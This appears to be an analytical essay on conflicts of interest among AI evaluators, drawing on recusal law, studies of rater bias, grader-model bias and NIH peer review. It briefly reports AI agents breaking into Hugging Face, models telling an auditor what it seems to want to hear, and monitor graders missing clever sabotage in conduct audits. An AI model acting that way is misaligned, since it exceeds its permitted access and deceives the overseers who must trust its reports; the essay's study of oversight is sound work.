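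Lawmakers are still deciding who will choose these evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers American proposals from state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry. The centre also warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. In Europe, the AI Office held a workshop on the same problem and published its report as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

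Insurers would have a different stake from hired evaluators. An insurer that covers a developer's losses pays when it underestimates a danger, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and to charge more for a risky model. But it has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the policy pays at most $500 million, and a $4 million inspection would halve the chance. The inspection would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $2.5 million in expected claims, which is less than the inspection costs. Insurers are thus better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as a business agent deleting a customer's files, than to catastrophes.

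Insurance wouldn't necessarily bring in new people either. A co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, who signed the Forum's letter, also sits on METR's board and once advised Transluce. An insurer that commissioned METR or Transluce to inspect a model would need its own rule for such ties.

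## Raters with political or moral commitments

Pooled funding and random assignment can reduce a developer's influence over an evaluator, but they don't change the evaluator's beliefs. A rater who thinks abortion is murder and one who thinks it is a right may score a chatbot's answer about abortion differently, even though neither earns anything from the score.

Whether a political or moral conviction is a stake depends on what it is about. Believing that a model is dangerous isn't a stake, because the evaluator gains nothing if others accept a false verdict. Wanting the model kept off the market comes closer, because a finding of danger gives the evaluator what they want even if it is wrong. Many people who believe a model is dangerous also want it kept off the market. Courts have long dealt with the same mixture in judges, and they give more weight to the groups a judge has joined than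 to the judge's opinions.

### Views a judge already holds

*Laird v. Tatum* concerned the US Army's surveillance of civilians' political activity. Justice Rehnquist had rejected the plaintiffs' legal view in earlier Senate testimony. The government won 5–4 with Rehnquist in the majority, and the plaintiffs asked him to disqualify himself.

In *Memorandum of Mr. Justice Rehnquist*, Rehnquist refused to recuse himself and cited what earlier justices had done. Hugo Black had helped to write a law on wages and hours as a senator, and later sat in the case that upheld it. Felix Frankfurter had helped to draft a law limiting court orders against unions, and later sat in a leading case on its scope. Rehnquist argued that most justices reach the Court in middle age with opinions about the Constitution, and that a justice whose mind was still a blank slate would show "lack of qualification, not lack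 of bias". He thought chance largely determined whether those opinions had become public. A rule against stated views would therefore remove candid judges and keep those who had the same opinions but never voiced them.

This argument works better for a view about the law than for a view about the case. Rehnquist had mentioned the Tatum lawsuit itself in his testimony, and he conceded that fair-minded judges might disagree with his decision not to recuse himself. Congress rewrote section 455 partly because of that decision, according to *Actors in the Judicial Process*. But the new ground for disqualifying former government lawyers covers only opinions on the particular case, not general views.

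Rehnquist treated personal ties more strictly than opinions. He recused himself from *United States v. Nixon*, the Watergate tapes case. According to The New York Times, he explained his different approach to the Watergate cases by citing a "close professional association" with John Mitchell, the former attorney general.

Even open irritation with one side does not necessarily disqualify a judge. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court case, protesters were accused of spilling blood at a military base. The same judge had convicted one of them, a priest, after an earlier protest, and the defendants complained that he was impatient with their beliefs. The justices all agreed that he could sit. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that "bias" and "partiality" refer only to a wrongful disposition. A disposition can be wrongful because it is undeserved, rests on information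 the person should not have, or is too extreme to allow a fair judgment.

Scalia gave the example of an insurance claim, where a court may remove a juror who always votes for insurance companies but not one who always votes for whichever side the contract supports. Justice Kennedy and three colleagues agreed only with the result. They would have asked whether the judge had a hostility that "a fair-minded person could not set aside", and given less weight to its source.

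Judges apply a similar test when they remove jurors for cause, that is, for a specific reason that makes a juror unfit. In *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985), the Supreme Court asked whether a juror's views on the death penalty would "prevent or substantially impair" the juror's duties. Someone who opposes executions may serve if they will follow the law.

For a rater, the scoring guide takes the place of the contract in Scalia's example. Suppose raters must use the guide to judge whether a chatbot argues for and against gun control in equal depth. A gun owner who compares the depth of the two answers should stay, but a rater who marks down every argument for gun control, however thorough, should not. A developer can tell these raters apart by including some pairs of answers whose depth raters on both sides of the issue have already agreed on.

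### Joining a cause

In November 1998 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from arrest for alleged crimes against humanity. The human rights group Amnesty International had joined the appeal to argue for that result. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, who had voted with the majority, was an unpaid director and chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled.

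The Lords set the Pinochet ruling aside, although nobody had accused Lord Hoffmann of actual bias. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) explained that until then only a financial or property interest had disqualified an English judge automatically, with no inquiry into whether bias was likely. He extended the rule to a judge whose decision would promote a cause that the judge and one of the parties were pursuing together. Lord Goff added that the result did not depend on Hoffmann holding any view about Pinochet's extradition.

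The judges meant the ruling to be narrow. It depended on Amnesty being in effect a party that had joined to argue for a particular result, and on Hoffmann directing a closely allied charity that shared its aims. Browne-Wilkinson wrote that judges need not normally worry about charity work unless they have an active role like Hoffmann's. But he also wrote that an ordinary member of Amnesty would have been automatically disqualified, so his opinion leaves some doubt about how much involvement disqualifies a judge. A larger panel heard the appeal again and also ruled against Pinochet, though on far fewer charges.

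Applied to AI, these cases suggest that an assessor should be free to hold and publish opinions about the risks of AI. But assessors should not decide whether to certify a model if they have already declared it too dangerous to release, or if they direct a group campaigning to block or speed up its release.

### How far convictions shift ratings

Courts tolerate judges' opinions without measuring how they affect verdicts, but researchers have measured how raters' beliefs affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked 641 people to rate the toxicity of 15 online posts and surveyed their beliefs. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to see toxicity in posts written in African American English. A filter trained on their labels would tend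 to let through attacks on Black people and block harmless posts by Black writers.

A rule that prefers raters from outside the group under discussion, because they may have less at stake, can still select raters with leanings of their own. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from raters inside and outside the groups that posts targeted. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. The study uses the insiders' rating as the reference, which is itself a judgement about whose opinion should prevail.

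Party politics has a strong effect too. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied Birdwatch, a programme in which Twitter users wrote notes on misleading posts and rated one another's notes. Users were more likely to write critical notes about posts by political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Their politics predicted these judgements far better than the content did. The critical notes may still have been accurate, since partisans on each side could have checked only the other side's false claims. It is harder to justify the low ratings of opponents' notes in this way.

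Whether a rater's political or moral lean is a fault depends on what the developer wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for people whose judgements help to train a model. They may extend the designers' own judgement, supply independent evidence about moral, social or other facts, or have some authority as representatives of the public. A rater who is meant to apply the designers' standard makes an error whenever a conviction overrides it. A rater who supplies evidence may be wrong, but raters with different convictions can correct one another. If raters represent the public, removing them for their convictions defeats the purpose of having representatives.

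### Graders with politics

Grader models can have political leanings too. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) summarises many studies in which most leading models leaned left on polarised topics. In some of that research, models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones, which is directly relevant to grading.

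A developer that wanted to pick graders by their politics would first have to measure those politics, which is difficult. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models a 62-question political test scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Their averages ran from −1.23 to −0.42. When the prompt hinted at the politics of the person asking, the models adjusted their answers to match, shifting eight times as much to the right as to the left. The paper attributes this to a habit of pleasing the audience rather than a fixed ideology. Models that start on the left also have more room to move right, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a grader's answers to a questionnaire are a weak guide to how it will score.

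Studies also disagree about the political leanings of individual models. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which chose its graders partly for ideological diversity, cites some evaluations that found Grok left-leaning, like most other models, and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three graders from different parts of the political spectrum it measures: a Grok model on the right, a GPT model on the left and a Claude model near the middle. They scored three control answers on a scale where positive means left. The clearly left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5. The graders barely differed on the balanced answer (a standard deviation of 1.59), so averaging their scores could not bring the result back to zero. Either the three graders share a lean or the supposedly balanced answer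 tilted left, and a single balanced answer is not enough to tell which.

### When another company's model did the grading

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias, and each used its own model as the main grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, five per topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering one side more fully. By this measure, the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than GPT-4o and o3. But GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models tested, and OpenAI reported no scores from another company's grader. So readers can't tell how much of the 30% came from less biased answers and how much from the grader scoring text like its own more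 favorably.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to defend a Republican health policy and another to defend a Democratic one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude grader scored two rivals slightly above both Claude models, which is evidence against crude favouritism. Another weakness of the comparison is that the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions.

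Anthropic then had other models repeat some of the grading. On even-handedness, Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Chance alone could produce much of this agreement. Two graders who each called 89.5% of pairs even-handed, the average of the six scores, would agree on about 81% even if their verdicts were unrelated (0.895² + 0.105²).

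Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Llama 4's scores differed most between the two graders, Claude and GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of replies in which one reply only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a better-argued case. Claude failed such pairs. The graders seem to have applied different standards of even-handedness. Bias toward a grader's own model family doesn't explain the gap, because Llama is related to neither. The scoring method may have contributed, since Anthropic took Claude's scores from token probabilities and GPT-5's from its written answers.

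Anthropic concluded that the results did not depend strongly on the grader. That conclusion is reasonable but limited. Adding GPT-5 as a grader can reveal bias toward a company, but not a political lean that Claude and GPT-5 share.

Researchers who reused the test have been more cautious. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls its gains only "directional" because Claude Haiku 4.5 graded models that had learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5's text. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which looks at how models treat countries in conflict, used a Claude grader but tested no Anthropic models. A second grader, GLM-4.7, rescored everything, and both graders rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden. Hiding the names changed the scores little, which is better evidence about the graders' political lean than switching to another company's grader would be.

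### How Community Notes uses partisans

Birdwatch is now Community Notes, on the platform X. It lets partisans rate and then adjusts for their partisanship. In the version that Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described in *Birdwatch* (2022), the software predicts how helpful rater u will find note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the overall average, i(u) is how generous the rater is, and i(n), the note's intercept, is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if they differ. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, and raters are never asked about their politics. It penalises large intercepts more than large viewpoint factors, so a note gets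 a high intercept only if shared politics can't explain its support. A note needs an intercept of about 0.40 to appear as helpful.

Suppose μ + i(u) is 0.30 for every rater, and the factor is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. 100 people rate two notes, and 95 of them are on the right.

| Note | Intercept i(n) | Viewpoint factor f(n) | Predicted rating from the left | Predicted rating from the right | Plain average |
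|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

A plain average would put note B first, because most of the raters share its viewpoint. Ranking the notes by intercept instead puts note A first and makes it the only one to appear, without requiring any rater to withdraw.

The method resembles the one Awuni and colleagues used for grader models, with a product of viewpoints in place of the same-family term. It shares a weakness with that method, since an error that appeals equally to both sides goes into the intercept. An accurate note that one side refuses to accept will also get a low intercept, because the score measures agreement across a divide and not correctness. The method needs many people who have rated many of the same items, so a developer with thousands of ratings of political answers could use it, but a regulator with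 three outside assessors could not.

### Who is left without the committed

Excluding raters for strong convictions would mostly leave people who had thought little about the subject, and would remove many of the people a bad answer would hurt. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, and the people who hold those views can best judge whether it has. American death-penalty cases suggest that exclusion can also bias the group that remains. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court assumed that removing firm opponents of execution makes juries somewhat more likely to convict, although it allowed the practice.

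Indifference can also distort ratings. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three models label the stance of tweets about abortion. By the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed it, but one model labeled only 27.9% as opposed and the other two 43.9%. The models labeled many of the opposing tweets neutral. A researcher relying on any of them would have concluded that opponents were a minority in the sample.

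Those who favour exclusion can reply that being affected by an answer doesn't make someone accurate about it. Members of a group disagree with one another, and those who volunteer to rate may be its most committed activists. Balancing the raters also requires enough people on each side, and a rater who decides alone has nobody to correct them. These are good reasons to recruit raters carefully and avoid relying on one person. They don't justify removing people for their beliefs, because their replacements will have leanings too, and those may be harder to see. Removal makes sense for raters on any side who won't apply the scoring guide.

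### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026, after prominent figures in AI called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said groups linked to the movement were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the campaign call it a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

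The evaluators whom critics attacked included people at METR. Curi reports that critics also objected to the evaluators' ties to the companies they would police. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders.

An opinion about borders has no bearing on whether a model can automate research. The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is closer to the evaluator's subject, but so is President Trump's view that "the whole thing is a hoax". A rule that disqualified people for only one of these beliefs would largely determine the verdict. Disqualifying people for either would leave only assessors who had studied AI for years without forming a view of its dangers, much like the judge with a blank mind whom Rehnquist described.

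One of the complaints concerns a family tie. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. Under section 455, a judge is automatically disqualified if their spouse sits on a party's board, regardless of either spouse's views on altruism. Given the timing, the rule probably would not have disqualified the investigator in this case, unless talks about the seat had begun earlier. But it would bar the investigator from any assessment of OpenAI while Christiano is on the board.

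The Pinochet ruling suggests that if an effective altruist group formally asked a regulator to block a model, an evaluator who sat on the group's board should withdraw from the case. Merely agreeing with effective altruism, which is a loose collection of people and organisations, is not like directing Amnesty's charity. A grant from the group would raise the separate question of financial dependence.

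It is also unclear which way the supposed bias runs. Evaluators who fear catastrophe might exaggerate a model's dangers, while evaluators with friends at AI companies might play them down. The movement could encourage both errors, since Scribner notes that *Time* found deep ties to it among Anthropic's early staff and funders. METR's reviews do not clearly support either accusation, because METR rated the risk of catastrophe as low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold. A better test would be to give the same evidence to assessors with opposite views of AI risk and record each one's estimate before they confer.

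The more serious complaint is about the evaluators as a group. Bak-Coleman says that the network of funders and evaluators grew with effective altruist money. He has a strong conviction too, since he dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", but that doesn't make him wrong about the network. If most qualified evaluators share an outlook, their mistakes may overlap, and replacing one with another will change little. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise, but having them do the evaluations would replace evaluators who have convictions with evaluators who have a financial stake. A regulator could require each panel to include someone who doubts the catastrophic risks and someone who takes them seriously, and publish their disagreements.

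## The expertise lost when conflicted evaluators are excluded

People usually learn a subject by working in it, and the work gives them ties. *The Quality of Expertise* gives a reason to expect bias even where no money is involved. People research questions they think are promising, so those who know most about a question tend to be too optimistic about it. A rule that removes biased evaluators will therefore also remove knowledge. The economist Danielle Li measured the effects of both bias and knowledge in NIH's grant review panels.

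### Reviewers who had cited the applicant

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) asked whether panels choose better or worse when their members work in the applicant's area. She counted a reviewer as tied to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The study left out closer ties, such as joint papers or a shared employer, because NIH already kept reviewers with those ties out of the discussion and the vote.

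An earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 and describes the method in detail. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, and checked whether those cited by more permanent panel members did better. Simply comparing applicants with and without ties would have been misleading, because good scientists get cited more. Permanent members serve for four years, attend every discussion and typically give the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting. Temporary members come in when needed and assess one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times, but permanent members have more influence.

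Each additional permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. The increase could come from favouritism, or it could come from knowledge, since a reviewer who understands a good proposal can argue for it more confidently.

To separate favouritism from expertise, Li needed to measure the quality of the proposals, including the rejected ones. Applicants for the grants she studied need such strong preliminary results that they often publish the work whether or not they win. She found articles that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too early for the grant to have funded them, and counted their later citations. Favouritism should raise the chances of applicants with ties to a reviewer by the same amount whatever the quality of their proposals, while expertise should make those chances depend more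 steeply on quality.

Li found both bias and expertise. Bias raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points for each tie to a permanent panel member, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. For applicants with one tie, an extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points if the tie was to a temporary member and by 1.09 points if it was to a permanent one, so the panel responded about 60% more strongly to quality when the tie was to a permanent member. Li's later estimates put the ratio nearer two to one.

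She also split the applications by quality. In most versions of that analysis, a permanent tie clearly helped the best quarter of proposals and made no detectable difference to the worst quarter. Expertise alone should have hurt the worst proposals, because a reviewer who knows the area can see their flaws. Perhaps favouritism offset that harm.

### A small net gain

Li then recalculated every applicant's chances as though permanent ties had no influence, and re-ranked the applications while keeping the number of grants the same. About 2,500 applications would have had a different outcome, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in average quality at around 3%. In the published abstract, Li claims only that the benefits of expertise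 "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

The panels differed from one another by much more than this. An application one standard deviation better had a 6.3% higher chance of funding at the median panel and a 13.3% higher chance at the 75th percentile. At the worst quarter to third of panels, better applications were less likely to be funded. Removing the influence of ties would have lowered the median from 6.3% to 4.7%. NIH would probably gain more from improving its worst panels than from any rule about citations between reviewers and applicants.

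Li's estimate comes from simulating a panel that ignored its ties, but a real ban would also change who sat on the panel. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because a field that overrates its insiders will cite them more, which makes favouritism look like insight. Li reduced this problem by comparing applicants with the same number of citers.

The most important limit is that she studied only ties that NIH considered harmless. Her result supports letting a specialist in deceptive behaviour assess a model that a fellow specialist helped to test. It gives much weaker support for letting employees approve their own company's model, because they have a far larger stake than a reviewer who once cited an applicant.

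Experts aren't always biased in favour of their own field. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch reports a peer-review study by Stephen Gallo and colleagues in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. These reviewers may have been unfair to rivals, or they may just have noticed more flaws.

Italy's national system for academic promotions assigns evaluators at random, so it offers more direct evidence of the value of skill. *Top Researchers on Committees* (2026) found that committees with better-published members chose candidates who later received more citations. Those members also made their colleagues work harder, so excluding a strong evaluator can reduce the effort of the rest of the committee as well as removing one good opinion. But two years of service reduced evaluators' own output by about 20% of a typical year's publications. If a recusal rule shrinks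 the pool, the remaining evaluators will bear more of that loss.

### The trade-off in numbers

Statisticians often measure the quality of an estimate by its expected squared error, which has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average amount by which an evaluator's scores are too high or too low, and variance measures how widely the scores scatter around their average. Suppose an expert with a stake scores a model 0.5 points too leniently on average, with a variance of 0.25. The expert's mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance, is 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. A neutral novice with no bias and a variance of 1 has a mean squared error of 1, so replacing the expert with the novice would double the error.

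Several novices together can be more accurate than the expert. Four independent novices have a combined error of 0.25, half the expert's. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.6 independent novices, and their combined error is 0.625, higher than the expert's 0.5.

| Evaluators | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error | Cost if lenient errors count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
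| Expert with a stake | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| One neutral novice | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Four novices, independent errors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Four novices, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Expert and four independent novices, averaged | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Excluding the expert reduces error when the replacements' variance plus the square of any bias they share is smaller than the expert's variance plus the square of the expert's bias. With one novice as the replacement, the expert's bias would have to exceed about 0.87. With four novices, exclusion reduces error even if the expert's bias is only 0.5, provided the novices' errors correlate at less than one third. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of novices can be more accurate than an expert with that bias, because their mean squared error never falls below the expert's 0.5.

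The last row of the table complicates the case for exclusion. Four independent novices have a lower error than the expert, but adding the expert as an equal fifth member lowers the panel's error further, from 0.25 to 0.18. Averaging reduces the expert's bias to 0.1, and the panel still gains from the expert's precision. In this example, the expert would make the panel worse only if the bias exceeded about 1.4. This calculation assumes that everyone scores separately, because an expert who can persuade the others will spread the bias to them.

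Excluding conflicted members can also make a committee's vote less accurate. Suppose an FDA advisory committee of 15 has two conflicted members, each 10 percentage points more likely to support approval, as Pham-Kanter's figures suggest. Suppose also that 60% of all unconflicted experts favour the drug, and that the committee's vote is an estimate of that share. The two members raise the expected vote for approval by about 1.3 points, which adds 0.0002 to the squared error. Excluding them leaves 13 votes, and the smaller sample adds about 0.0025. This is over ten times as much error as the bias adds, or about seven times as much if members' votes correlate at 0.5. If the FDA fills the seats with equally good people who have no conflict, exclusion makes the vote very slightly more accurate.

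The FDA studies can't show whether conflicted members know more, because they compare members' votes with other members' votes or with investors' expectations. To find out, researchers would have to check the votes against what later happened to the drugs, such as withdrawals and new safety warnings.

### When a lenient mistake costs more

Squared error penalizes a verdict that is half a point too lenient as much as one that is half a point too harsh. This is usually wrong when a model could be dangerous, because a lenient mistake may release a dangerous model, while a harsh one only delays a safe product.

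The table's last column weights lenient errors three times as heavily as harsh ones and assumes that errors follow a bell curve. The expert's expected squared error nearly triples with this weighting, from 0.50 to 1.46, because about 96% of the unweighted error comes from verdicts that are too lenient. A neutral evaluator's weighted squared error only doubles, because their errors are equally likely to be lenient or harsh. Four novices with correlated errors now do better than the expert, as they would at any weight above about 1.7.

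A single novice never does better than this expert, no matter how heavily lenient errors are weighted. Even an unbiased evaluator who is often badly wrong will often be badly wrong in the lenient direction. A developer therefore can't make a safety verdict more cautious just by assigning it to someone neutral.

The direction of the stake matters too. An expert with an equally large bias towards harshness, such as one who works for a rival, would produce a loss of only 0.54. A regulator worried mainly about dangerous releases could reasonably exclude a developer's friends more readily than its competitors. But the regulator would then accept more unjustified delays, and competitors would have a reason to cause them.

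### Strong graders and weak ones

Excluding a conflicted grader model loses little expertise when another company has an equally capable model. Exclusion is harder when the strongest available grader belongs to the family under test, which can easily happen to a developer at the frontier. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends a judge from another family for comparisons between vendors, but acknowledges that its own chatbot tests use a judge from the same family as one of the compared models.

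A weaker grader from outside the family has biases of its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of each provider's most accurate model as the key for marking other models on multiple-choice questions. Each grader overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones. It accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

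Suppose a grader knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions. A strong model gets those 80 right and 10 more, while a weak model gets only 60 of the 80 and none of the other 20. When two models in one of the study's datasets were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, the grader would give the strong model 80 + 6 = 86 marks instead of 90, and the weak model 60 + 12 = 72 instead of 60. The gap would shrink from 30 marks to 14. A developer that switched to this grader to avoid favouritism would introduce a bias against its best model.

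Other studies also link how well a model grades a task to how well it performs that task. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that graders judged other models' answers significantly more accurately on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Some of that difference may come from the questions, since a hard question may be hard for any grader to mark. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) maintains that a model's performance at a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task, though it discusses the common counterargument that comparing answers is easier than producing them.

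Overall strength is only a rough guide, however. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measures a grader's accuracy under eight conditions, including factual errors, omissions and changes in the length of an answer. Graders with high overall accuracy could still be weak on particular conditions, and the gap between smaller and larger models in the same family varied by condition. A somewhat weaker outside grader may therefore be good enough if it does well on the kind of error that matters in the test.

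A panel of weaker graders might also replace a strong one, as the four independent novices do in the table. Results conflict on whether this works. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites one study in which only the largest graders matched human judgements, and another in which a panel of small graders from different families agreed with people more closely than one large grader did. It also cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Consistent scores can still be wrong because repeating a test measures only the grader's random variation.

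*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is less encouraging about panels. Its panel of three language models, set to reason at length, did worse than the most accurate single grader on eight sets of tasks, though the shortfall was clear on only two. The panel did better on one set, by a single pair of verdicts. In 84 cases, Jev, another grader in the study, was confidently wrong when judged against the human labels, and the panel gave the same wrong answer every time. This agreement suggests that the graders share blind spots, but some of the human labels may also have been wrong.

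Random error matters less for grader models than for people because the models score so many more items. In Anthropic's audit of about 4,100 sessions, a grader with a variance of 1 per session would add about 0.0002 to the expected squared error of the average, if its errors were independent. A bias of 0.1 in every session would add 0.01, about 40 times as much. The case for keeping a strong grader from the same family therefore has to rest on the outside grader's systematic errors rather than its random ones.

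Those failures may be serious in an audit of conduct. A grader that can't follow clever sabotage will probably mark it as harmless, so its errors will lean towards leniency, as a conflicted grader's might. A developer that wants to keep a model from its own family as the grader for this reason should show that the available outsiders miss misconduct that its own model catches, rather than rely on general claims about capability.

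### People who know the system

When human evaluators are excluded, few people can replace them. Few people outside a developer know how it trained a model, which incidents occurred or what its staff have already tried, and those who do know have often worked there.

Adding outsiders helps only if their errors are largely independent, and outsiders who rely on the same briefing from the developer will share any mistake in it. If three more teams had relied on the doubtful assurance about training that Anthropic gave METR in 2025, all of them could have reached the same wrong conclusion. Direct access to the training records would make their errors less correlated, and might improve the result more than adding another team.

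A developer can reduce the expertise lost by excluding its own employees if it gives outsiders enough time with the system that they are no longer novices and lets them gather evidence separately. A company that refuses both can't fairly argue that its employees must judge the model because nobody else understands it, since the company controls much of that difference in knowledge.

### Vermeule's case against absolute impartiality

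The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has defended this sort of weighing in general terms. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), he calls the maxim that no one may judge their own cause a "misleading half-truth" and points out that public law breaks it constantly. Many American legislatures set their members' salaries and draw the districts those members run in. Agencies write rules, prosecute violations and decide the resulting cases. Each Supreme Court justice rules on motions for their own recusal, and nobody can review the decision.

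Some of these conflicts are unavoidable, because whoever receives the power will have an interest in how it is used. Courts accept this for judges under the rule of necessity. In other cases an impartial decision-maker is available, but the disadvantages of using one are too great. Vermeule argues that impartiality can conflict with expertise, an institution's independence, and "energy", his term for how active and motivated officials are. Appointing someone new also has direct costs. Rule-makers should therefore look for the best overall set of precautions, even if some self-dealing remains possible. Preventing self-dealing by one body may also increase it in another.

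These arguments also apply to AI. Staff red-teamers can attack a model every day, while an outside team may have two weeks, so excluding staff would reduce both the amount of testing and the knowledge behind it. A regulator that gave the verdict to a competitor instead of the developer would replace one stake with another. On Vermeule's view, an objection to a conflicted evaluator is incomplete until the objector has compared that evaluator with the realistic alternatives.

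But Vermeule goes further and says the maxim isn't even a presumption to which the law makes exceptions. This is harder to accept for AI evaluation, because someone has to decide whether expertise outweighs bias in a particular case. If the developer decides, it is judging whether it may judge its own cause. It also knows better than its critics how good its staff and graders are, and has an interest in exaggerating. A presumption in favour of exclusion would make the developer prove to someone else that it needs the conflicted evaluator. That is compatible with Vermeule's cost-benefit reasoning, since he asks only that rule-makers weigh all the harms, which would include the harm of letting a conflicted party do the weighing.

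### Trust apart from accuracy

Another reply to Vermeule is that impartiality has value even when it doesn't make verdicts more accurate. Vermeule himself quotes an early version of this argument from Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes wrote that if one party may be the judge, fairness requires that the other may be too, however fit the first is for the job. He also wrote that when an arbitrator stands to gain from one side's victory, "no man can be obliged to trust him".

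Modern administrative law has a similar idea. Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a description of independence as the framework that secures impartiality both in the minds of a tribunal's members and "in the perception of the public". An AI developer could be impartial without the public perceiving it that way.

An evaluator's expertise is also wasted if people don't trust the evaluator enough to act on it. In Li's theoretical model of a grant panel, one reviewer knows more about proposals in their own area but also wants to fund them. The panel follows the reviewer's advice while the bias is small and ignores it once the bias passes a certain level. Customers could ignore a developer's safety verdict for the same reason. Suppose a developer's own evaluators are right 90% of the time but only 40% of customers act on what they report, while outsiders are right 80% of the time and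 90% of customers act on what they report. A customer would then act on a correct verdict 36% of the time with the insiders and 72% with the outsiders. A customer would also act on a wrong verdict 4% of the time with the insiders and 18% with the outsiders. The outsiders are therefore the better choice only if acting on a wrong verdict does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as acting on a correct one does good.

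Expected bias can also change what people do before anyone judges them. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes Li asking whether a researcher who expects NIH to be biased against her field would put as much effort into her work or her application. Li also says, in the American Economic Association's account, that a field that looks like a club may deter students from minorities or rural institutions from entering it. Her estimate of a 3% loss from ignoring ties leaves out these effects because it takes the applications as given. A small AI developer that expected a grader to favour its own model family might likewise not enter its model in a public comparison.

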